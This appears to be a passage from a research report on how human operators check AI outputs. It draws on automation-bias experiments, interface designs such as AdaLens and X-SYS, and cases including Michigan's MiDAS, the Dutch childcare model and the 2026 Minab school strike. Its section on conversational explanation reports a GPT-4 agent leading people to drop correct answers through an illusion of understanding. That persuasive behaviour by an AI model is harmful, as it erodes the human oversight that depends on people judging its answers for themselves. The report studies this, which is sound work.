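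*AdaLens*, a system for following long analyses by agents, provides some of what this requires. Its developers, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), worked for six months with three researchers who regularly use AI for data analysis. One said that existing tools emphasise the final report and offer little structured access to the steps behind it. Another had to save scripts and intermediate results explicitly because they were otherwise temporary.

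AdaLens displays an agent's analysis as a timeline, in which a line for each column of the dataset runs through the steps that used it. The user can click on a finding to see the code, output and charts behind it. A side panel summarises which columns and types of finding the agent has covered, so the user can notice that it never looked at, say, payment frequency. While the agent is working, the user can tell it to ignore a column or explore a finding further, and can pause or stop a line of inquiry.

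Participants in a user study gave AdaLens a mean score of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The score indicates that they found it easy to use, but does not show whether they caught more false findings with it.

*VeriGraph* (2026) requires the agent to link each claim to the code it ran and the raw data it used, and trains it by rewarding these links as well as correct answers. An officer could follow a link and discover that a percentage came from the wrong column. But a chance pattern can also be fully linked to genuine records and a correct calculation, so the officer would still need to know what else the agent had tried.

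The position paper *Changing the Paradigm from Dynamic Queries to LLM-generated SQL Queries* (2025) proposes letting users edit the database queries a language model writes, as well as read an explanation of them.

### The system behind the interface

All of these remedies depend on the system behind the screen. A button for rerunning an old flag is useless if the office has not kept the old model. X-SYS, the architecture that Labarta and colleagues proposed in February 2026, starts from the premise that each new way for a user to interact with an explanation needs new support from the underlying system. The table applies some of their examples to the benefits office.

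| What the officer wants to do | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| Change the earnings figure and see the new score | A fast rerun or approximation, and a check that the new value is possible |
| Compare the March result with February's | Stored versions of the model and data, with identifiers that don't change |
| Move from a district's total to one claimant | Indexed records, consistent totals and provenance at each level |
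| Return to a test from yesterday | A saved history that only authorised people can open |

X-SYS has four design goals. Scalability means handling more users, more computation and a wider range of needs, from one developer's debugging to a large audit. Traceability means being able to reconstruct which model, data and settings produced an explanation. Responsiveness means answering quickly enough not to interrupt the user's thinking. Adaptability means developers can add or replace explanation methods without stopping the system.

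The architecture divides the work among five components. If the officer changes the earnings figure in the March case, the interface services turn the change into a request. Orchestration and governance check the officer's permissions, look for a stored answer and route the request. The data services supply the original record, the model services run the right version of the model, and the explanation services identify what changed. Governance can also keep a log of the exchange for auditors. Because the components communicate in agreed formats, developers can redesign the screen without rewriting the explanation software.

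The four qualities can conflict. Storing answers makes the system faster, but to stay traceable, it has to label each answer with the versions of the model and data used to produce it. It also has to keep those versions, which take up more space as the dataset grows.

Labarta and colleagues built SemanticLens on this plan. It lets users explore the internal components of image models. A user can type "pasta" and find a component that responds to pictures of carbonara. In another example, a medical model misclassified a picture of a melanoma, a skin cancer, because someone had added the word "regular" to the picture. When the user suppressed a component that responded to text in images, the model identified the melanoma.

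SemanticLens does the slow work in advance by preparing descriptions of the model's components, so a search only has to compare the user's words with stored data. This shows that developers can build a working system from the five components, and that precomputation can support questions in ordinary language.

It is much less informative about the benefits office, because the components of a trained image model stay the same until someone retrains or replaces it, whereas payment records change every day. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the design in other fields, measured the four qualities under realistic load, or established whether it helps designers or improves users' understanding. Nobody yet knows whether such a system would stay fast and traceable with 200 officers questioning 10 million records at once.

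## Errors missed in a single task

Since one data query can reveal that a flag is based on the earnings of someone else with the same name, it is tempting to conclude that a query function will stop officers from asking the wrong person for money. That conclusion depends on five further claims:

1. The error leaves a trace that the interface can show, such as a different date of birth on the employer's report.
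2. The officer looks at the report.
3. The officer recognises that the dates differ and that this matters.
4. The officer has time to do so before deciding.
5. The officer acts on the discovery by rejecting the flag.

If any of these five claims is false, the error gets through. Even if each were true in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones were, all five would be true in only 59% (0.9⁵). Researchers have tested most of them, usually by giving people some wrong advice and recording who follows it.

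### Whether the error leaves a trace

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an AI system's answer only if it lets them verify the answer. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution can take extremely long but checking one is quick.

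A list of influential features doesn't let an operator check whether a prediction is correct. A model might predict that a defendant will reoffend because of the defendant's age and earlier arrests. Both facts may be correct, and the model may have relied on them, but neither shows whether the defendant will reoffend. No query could reveal an error when the prediction is made, because the event that would expose it has not happened yet. Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model largely irrelevant to individual decisions, although they accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model.

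They support the argument with a table of 29 experimental results, which they classify by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI system's answer. In 24 of these, it did not. In 21 of the 24, people working with the system did not outperform the better of the system alone and people alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when shown only the system's answers and its confidence. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the system outperformed both the system alone and people alone.

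Fok and Weld found this pattern by classifying published experiments whose results were already known. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and other questions with a definite answer, so something else about those tasks may have helped. Outperforming both the person alone and the system alone is also a stricter test than catching some errors.

A check can show that the system's explanation is wrong without showing whether its answer is right. If the path it gives through a maze crosses a wall, the maze may still have a way through. Similarly, a flag can still be right when one of the records behind it is wrong.

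Operators cannot detect some data errors from the records they have. If an employer types £1,240 instead of £940 and never corrects it, every record in the office will show the wrong figure. In many experiments, researchers make sure that the available evidence contradicts the wrong advice, so the results show how often people catch detectable errors.

### How much operators check

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could measure whether people looked at a reading because their simulation hid each one until someone clicked on it. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a part such as a valve failed, they had to identify the fault and order a repair. A quarter of them worked without help. The others had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault and, in some versions,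 also listed the steps to take or carried them out. The students had a long training session the day before, and the researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses.

The researchers had worked out which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis. While the aid was working correctly, the students opened 93.5% of these on average. They checked less when checking took more work:

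| What the check required | Share of necessary checks completed |
|---|---|
| Two readings | 97.6% |
| Three or four readings | 93.1% |
| Two readings and two interventions in the system | 91.1% |

Students with the most automated aid, which carried out the repair steps for them, were the most likely to leave out the interventions.

These are high rates, but the students had just been told to check and knew they were in an experiment. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by the same group with worse results, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of these errors seemed to come from incomplete checking.

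### Looking without noticing

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the readings clearly contradicted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 correctly identified the same fault.

The aid raised the students' rate of correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for those working alone. Even with the wrong diagnosis included, the aided students were right about 98% of the time. But they missed a fault that almost everyone caught without the aid.

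Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right. This suggested that some students had looked at the readings without taking them in.

Manzey and colleagues tested this with another 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower one. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble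 recalling what they had checked.

Logging whether officers open the employer's report therefore doesn't confirm that they are checking. The log would have shown a complete check for most of the students who made the mistake in the first experiment. Asking officers to type in the date of birth from the report might be a better test, because they would have to read it.

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. Half of the 88 students met one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only two of those 44 accepted the wrong one at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in between made no significant difference.

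However, people may need to experience the same kind of error that they will later have to catch. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience faults that did not set off the alarm. These participants became better at noticing faults without an alarm, but were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, showing officers overpayments that the system missed might not prepare them for payments that it wrongly flags.

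### How analysts check an AI-written analysis

Unlike the students, who had a fixed set of readings to check, someone who receives a finished data analysis has to decide what to check. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company do this. OpenAI's Code Interpreter had written the analyses, and the participants could see its explanation and code, and the original, intermediate and final tables. They could sort and filter the tables but not ask the AI further questions.

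The errors were easy to overlook. One question was how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI counted every unit, but the person asking wanted the number of different products. Another analysis listed the top-rated Nivea products but missed those under the brand name "Nivea Men".

In 41 of 52 checks, participants started with the procedure, meaning what the AI had done. Once they noticed a possible problem, they often turned to the data to see whether the numbers made sense. For example, the participant who noticed the missing Nivea products filtered the original table by brand and looked at individual items. Participants also used the data to check the procedure, and traced where a number came from by looking at the procedure. This supports letting operators move easily between reasoning queries and data queries.

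Some participants noticed problems because of what they already knew. One thought 2,800 flights in a day seemed like a lot, and another knew that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film. An interface can display the number or the title, but the operator needs this kind of knowledge to notice that it looks wrong.

In the study by Gu and colleagues, 39 of the 52 checks involved a real error, but participants noticed a possible problem in only 34 checks. They therefore suspected nothing in at least five of the faulty analyses, even though every participant had just practised on an analysis with an error. The study was not designed to measure how many errors people catch.

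One participant used the AI's explanation to work out what the final table should look like, then accepted a wrong result because the table matched. The explanation and the table contained the same error, so comparing them could not expose it. An officer who reads the system's reasons before opening the employer's report could be misled in the same way. It would be safer to estimate the answer first, or to compare the AI's answer with a source it did not use. Gu and colleagues similarly advise analysts to write down what they expect and make quick checks against it.

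### Whether interactive explanations help

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether explanations help people spot wrong predictions, which the TalkToModel study did not. It used three tasks, with 1,296 people in each. In two, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release before trial. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

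Some participants saw a fixed explanation that highlighted important features. Others could change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and watch how the prediction changed. Half of the cases were unlike the training data. In the crime tasks, for example, the model was trained only on data from older defendants, and the defendants in these cases were younger. The model's accuracy on pretrial release was 68.4% for familiar cases and 55.0% for unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues expected people to be better at spotting the model's mistakes in the unfamiliar cases.

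The results partly supported this. Participants agreed with fewer wrong predictions about younger defendants in the pretrial task, and under some conditions in the reoffending task, but not in the biography task. Compared with fixed explanations, interactive ones did not improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions in any of the three tasks, although participants in the crime tasks found the interactive explanations more useful.

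The interactive explanations may have drawn attention to the wrong things. People who used them were more likely to name age as important in the pretrial task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. Liu and colleagues suspect that the explanations reinforced existing biases. In a pilot study, one participant understood how the controls worked but did not know what to do with them.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested whether conversation works better. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also question the model through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats, or an agent based on GPT-4. One of the chats steered participants towards the features they had relied on in their first decision.

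| How participants could question the model | Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | Changed a wrong answer when the model was right | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat about the participant's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 minutes |
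| GPT-4 agent | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every way of questioning the model made participants significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer. This effect was significantly stronger with the GPT-4 agent than with the dashboard. People who used the agent also had a less accurate idea of which features influenced the model. The researchers think the interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding, which made the model more persuasive whether or not it was right.

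This is strong evidence against assuming that reasoning queries protect operators from errors. It is much weaker evidence about data queries, because participants could ask how the model used an applicant's income but not who had reported the income or whether it was correct. Participants were also mostly laypeople, and those using the chats had to view at least two explanations for each application, even if they had no question.

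Most of this does not show in the accuracy figures, which did not differ significantly. People lost some correct answers and gained others. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out a related problem in earlier research, where explanations had improved accuracy only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team. If a model is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, an explanation that persuades the person to always agree will raise their accuracy to 90% but also let through every one of the model's errors.

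### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest why some explanations help and others don't. They treat over-reliance, or accepting a wrong AI answer, as the result of a choice. A person can accept the answer, verify it or do the task alone, and weighs the effort of each option against its benefits. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes verifying much easier.

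A simple inequality captures the idea. Let *p* be the chance that a result is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the cost of letting the error through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one in 20 of an agent's recommendations is wrong, a check reveals 80% of errors, and each missed error gives the officer an extra hour of work. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, so it is worthwhile if it takes one minute but not if it takes five. If a better agent is wrong only once in 100 cases, the saving falls to about half a minute, and even a one-minute check takes longer than it saves. Better AI can therefore lead officers to check less and miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

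The calculation also depends on whose burdens it includes. If the claimant suffers most of the harm from an error, an officer who considers only the extra work will check too little.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's path through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the AI's answer was wrong.

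The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves with less effort. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 cells, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

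In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that over-reliance can disappear when an error is obvious enough.

An interface could do something similar for the officer by placing the two dates of birth side by side and marking the difference. This only works for errors the designers anticipated. The maze experiments also used explanations that always exposed the mistake, but a language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. The officer may then have to open several records to find the error.

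### Time and competing work

None of these experiments directly tested how much time people need, but several suggest that time matters. In the loan study, participants with the GPT-4 agent took 40 minutes longer than those who saw only the prediction, or four minutes longer per application, though the totals may include the tutorial and questionnaires. At that rate, an officer with eight cases a day would spend about half an hour more.

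Operators also have other work to do while they check. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't solve it. Manzey and colleagues gave the students in their simulation two competing tasks, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and responding to an icon that appeared at random.

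They also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots, who have much less time than a benefits officer, had to deal with ice on an aircraft's wings or tail. Automated advice improved the pilots' decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no advice, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that the advice didn't fit. The effect was stronger when the system recommended what to do as well as reporting where the ice was.

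One remedy is to make people stop and think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But people also rejected correct advice more often, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### Acting on a discovered error

People rarely accept advice they know is wrong. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the second life-support experiment, only one was aware of all the contradictory readings, and he could not give a clear reason for his decision. The maze participants who saw the blue line consistently rejected the wrong exits.

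In the loan study, where people were less certain, many participants had reached the correct answer on their own, but nothing on the screen proved it, and they accepted the model's answer instead. A query that produces clear evidence, such as a different date of birth, should make it easier to reject a result than one that only raises a doubt.

Rejecting advice was also easy for the participants, who had no manager to persuade and no backlog of cases. An officer who must justify in writing every flag they reject, but not the ones they accept, has a reason to accept doubtful flags. The experiments did not test this kind of pressure.

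### What depends on the AI

The life-support aid followed a script and the maze AI was simulated, so those results do not depend on how good AI was at the time. They concern how people divide their attention and effort, which a newer model would not obviously change.

Other results depend more on the technology. Liu and colleagues used simple linear models that were often wrong, especially about unfamiliar cases. Gu and colleagues used analyses from a 2023 system, and current models would probably avoid many of its mistakes. The loan study's agent used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A current agent might describe the loan model more accurately, which could help people spot the model's errors. Or it might argue for the model's predictions more persuasively, which could lead people to miss more errors.

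Operators also see fewer failures when the AI is more accurate. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an officer with 40 cases a week will meet an error about once every 25 weeks, and may not notice it. A single early failure made the students much more likely to catch a later one, so an office could include known errors in training. It could also occasionally plant them among real cases, and remove any that officers miss before a letter reaches a claimant.

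## Errors that persist across many tasks

An officer who rejects a wrong flag resolves that case but doesn't fix the cause. Even if the benefits officers rejected every flag caused by the system misreading four-weekly pay, it would produce 80 more the following week.

### Why checking single cases misses the cause

Only one flag in 100 comes from this mistake about four-weekly pay, so an officer with 40 cases a week sees one every two or three weeks and has little reason to connect it with the last. In between, the officer sees about 50 flags that are wrong for other reasons, because half of all flags are wrong. Each flag caused by four-weekly pay also looks plausible by itself, because the claimant really did receive more money that month.

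A wrong record can last because corrections don't reach it. Suppose the system flags a claimant every month because a register still lists an address they left last year. The officer who gets the case in January confirms the move, closes the case and writes a note in the file. If the note never reaches the register, the system flags the claimant again in February. If the office assigns cases at random, a different officer may handle each of the year's 12 flags, in which case only the claimant sees the error recur.

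Wrong results can also become data for later decisions. If officers wrongly confirm half of the 80 weekly flags on claimants who are paid every four weeks, the office records 40 false overpayments a week, or 2,080 a year. When the developers retrain the model on past cases, it learns to treat four-weekly pay as a sign of overpayment. When one of these claimants is flagged again, an officer who checks their file for earlier problems will find the false overpayment, which will seem to support the new flag.

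### Asking about many cases at once

The pattern is much easier to see when someone puts the cases together. An officer could ask, "How many of this month's flags on people paid every four weeks turned out to be wrong?" If half of all flags are wrong, ten in a row would be wrong by chance only about one time in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). One officer would need about 25 weeks to see ten of these flags, but the whole office sees 16 a day.

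The system can answer only if it stores the outcome of each flag and how often each claimant is paid. Recording why an officer rejected a flag also helps. A reason such as "two paydays in one month" is more useful than "no overpayment" because it points to the cause. Officers may not have permission to open their colleagues' cases, but totals from those cases would be enough to alert them to a recurring error.

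Software could run the same comparison for every group, but among 2,400 groups with ten flags each, two or three would have all ten flags wrong by chance. With 20 flags per group, the chance that even one group would have all its flags wrong falls to about 0.2%.

False confirmations are harder to detect. If officers wrongly confirm 40 of the 80 flags and judge all the others correctly, half of the flags in this group look right in the records, about the same share as for everyone else, so the query finds nothing unusual. To expose the error, the office needs outcomes that do not depend on the first officer's decision, such as a second investigation of a random sample by someone who hasn't seen the first result. Successful appeals help too, but many people never appeal.

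### Correcting the source and alerting its users

An officer who finds a wrong record should be able to send a correction from the case screen to whoever maintains the record. Officers should not usually overwrite the record, because they may be mistaken and because an employer's report is evidence of what the employer said. Until the maintainer decides, the system can mark the entry as disputed wherever it appears. The officer also needs to see whether the maintainer has accepted the correction, because it may otherwise sit unanswered in a queue.

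Correcting a record does not repair the decisions people have already based on it. Suppose an employer admits that its March file put some earnings in the wrong month. If the system records which data each flag used, it can find the 300 flags that relied on the file and rerun them. Perhaps 120 disappear. Everyone who handled one of the 300 should get an alert, with the 120 marked as urgent, because a flag that remains may still be for the wrong amount. The system should also recheck the payments it did not flag, since the correction may reveal overpayments that the old figures hid.

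These alerts reach only the copies the system tracks. If a manager exported the March figures to a spreadsheet, or an agent summarised them in a report stored elsewhere, the old numbers stay in use unless the provenance records include those copies too.

### Data cascades

Faults often enter the data long before an operator sees a result. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa for uses such as health care and conservation. They use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that sets off a chain of harmful effects later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

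Cascades were hard to detect because developers had no clear measure of data quality. They tested their models with accuracy scores, which can be high even when the test data has the same fault as the training data. Cascades that began with conditions in the physical world took up to two or three years to appear, nearly always after the system was in use. One practitioner who worked on cancer detection said that a drop of oil or water could blur an image and lead a model to mistake the blur for cancer. In another project, a team lost four months of medical robotics data because documentation was missing.

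The percentages come from a small group of interviewees describing their own projects, so they do not show how common cascades are in general. The interviews also illustrate why an operator's question can come too late. A clinician who asks which image a diagnosis is based on will get the right image, but may have no way to learn that someone changed the lens or the cleaning routine two years earlier. Sambasivan and colleagues recommend catching faults earlier through better documentation and closer collaboration between developers and people who know the field.

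### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reported earnings with employers' records and could issue a fraud finding without human review.

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US federal appeals court decision, describes how this worked, according to the claimants who sued. Employers reported earnings by quarter, and the system spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost their job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other nine weeks. The system would assign $200 to every week, so the person would appear to have hidden earnings nine times. It then sent a questionnaire that did not explain the basis for the suspicion, often to an online account the person no longer used. If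 the person did not answer within ten days, the system could treat the silence as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the benefits in question.

*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Robert Charette, IEEE Spectrum, 2018) reports the results of the state's later reviews. Of the 40,195 fraud findings the system made alone over about two years, 85% were wrong. In another 22,589 cases, where people had some part in the decision, 44% were wrong. The lower figure suggests that human involvement helped, but the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still nearly 10,000 false findings.

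A query function would have made no difference in the fully automated cases, which had no operator to use it. Where staff were involved, a data query that returned the actual weeks of work would have exposed the averaging in the case being checked. To stop the error for everyone, somebody had to notice that the same formula had produced thousands of findings and have the authority to switch it off.

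### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority introduced a risk model in 2013 to flag childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave each application a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A civil servant reviewed the high-scoring applications but received no information about why a score was high. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no explanation either. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, demanded large repayments and drove many into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

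Amnesty argues that the model created a discriminatory loop by learning from earlier results. This can happen even if every review is accurate. In a hypothetical example, two groups each submit 10,000 applications, 5% of which contain mistakes. If the authority checks 2,000 applications from the first group and 400 from the second, chosen at random within each group, it will find about 100 mistakes in the first and 20 in the second. Anyone who counts only the discovered mistakes will conclude that the first group makes five times as many, and may check it even more. A reviewer who opens the 100 files will find a real mistake in each and have no reason to suspect a problem with how they were selected.

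With a reasoning query, the civil servants could have learned that nationality was raising scores. Some might have objected, but the authority had chosen the factor deliberately, so the answer would have shown the system working as designed. To show the harm, someone would have had to compare how often the authority checked each group with how often random checks found mistakes. The consequences also depended on law and policy. The authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and querying the system would not have changed that rule.

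### Wrong child-welfare scores in Allegheny County

Operators did better in a case where they had other evidence and some freedom to use it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. Staff had to investigate reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approved an exception.

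A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. The staff took the displayed scores into account, as their decisions changed after the tool was introduced. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

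The staff did not need an explanation of the score to resist it when it was wrong. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so they could judge the case from information the fault had not affected. This was not a controlled experiment, and staff were more likely to resist wrong scores but did not always do so. Still, it is better evidence about real work than a laboratory task, and it suggests that access to independent records can protect individual cases even when staff ask nothing about the model.

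Each override affected only one family's case, and the tool kept using the same faulty inputs for the next family. If staff had been able to record which input looked wrong, the county could have counted the overrides for each input and reported the most disputed inputs to the developers.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The conflict research group Airwars, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

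Anyone with satellite images can check some of the background. The New York Times (2026) found that the school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, but that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The newspaper also verified a video of a US-made Tomahawk missile hitting the base next door. The United States is the only country in the conflict that uses Tomahawks.

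The US government has confirmed much less. Fox News reported in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign. By June, according to Airwars (2026), the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, and had not admitted harming civilians. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and UN investigators said there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

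Central Command received the investigation's report in April, but it remains unpublished. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. On the record, a Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force the report's release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic, noted that the causes of the strike were still not public.

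### What unnamed officials say about the Minab record

Nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous sources. In March, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied outdated data that labelled the school as a military target, and that Central Command officers had used it to create the coordinates. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cites two sources who also said the intelligence was out of date. Several news organisations now agree on this point, though their sources may all be relying on the same inquiry.

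In June, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a remark in a digital intelligence tool (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, carried by the Los Angeles Times, 2026). The tool was not connected to the official database for developing targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

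That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering data by hand. The US Government Accountability Office publicly criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. A Pentagon document revised in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg still describes MIDB as the authoritative source. MIDB's replacement is years late. Such records are slow to update. When the military refreshed several thousand outdated North Korean targets from 2017, the critical ones took more than a year.

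Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, recounts earlier CNN reporting that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence. Two sources said they did so for "expediency". Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds from the same account that the platform for developing targets had built-in alerts to verify old information again, and that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. Fixed sites like the school came later, although a building's use can change.

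### Whether AI played a part in Minab

The Pentagon used AI widely in the campaign. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) quotes senior officials on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many sources of data on one screen and can suggest targets and ways to attack them. It's much less clear whether Maven contributed to this error. When reporters asked in March whether AI had a role, Central Command declined to say (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

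The first accounts of the Iran school strike blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. Albergotti writes that AI might have prevented the strike, since even a simple internet search could have found the school.

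Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the site entered Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

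These accounts can both be true, since people may have created and kept the wrong entry while the software carried it forward and made it look better supported than it was. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* raises this possibility, and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. The published evidence does not establish how much the software contributed. A similar error happened without modern AI in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building using outdated maps. Military planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site.

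### Whether a query would have prevented the strike

If CNN's sources are right, commanders already had the record's age, the most obvious thing to check about the data. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* states that such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. A warning that a commander can dismiss without new evidence gives little protection when speed is the priority. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

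An officer could also usefully have asked whether any analyst had reported a change at the site. As Bloomberg describes the systems, the targeting database would have returned nothing, because the 2019 remark was stored elsewhere. The officer could easily have taken the empty result as reassurance, unless the interface also listed the tools it had not searched.

According to Albergotti, a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally request a computer comparison of old and new images. But a reviewer looking at a single outdated picture would have had little reason to request one. The military could have required the comparison for every target whose record was older than a set number of years, and withheld approval until someone had looked at the result.

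Officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no member of such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. These functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already. An automatic check of every record addresses one of the weaknesses in the Minab case because it does not depend on an officer becoming suspicious. Someone still has to correct the database and hold back the strike in the meantime.

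## What operators need and what rules require

An office that wants its officers to catch wrong flags has to tell a developer what to build, and a regulator with the same aim has to write a rule. The requirement "Officers must be able to understand each flag" doesn't help either of them much, because it doesn't specify what to put on the screen or how to check that the display works.

A need is something operators must know to do their task. A capability is something the interface can do. A requirement is a statement that somebody can test or enforce. The table gives an example for each type of query in the benefits office.

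| Need | Capability | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the score rise since February? | The officer can put the two months side by side | The comparison appears within five seconds for any flag less than a year old |
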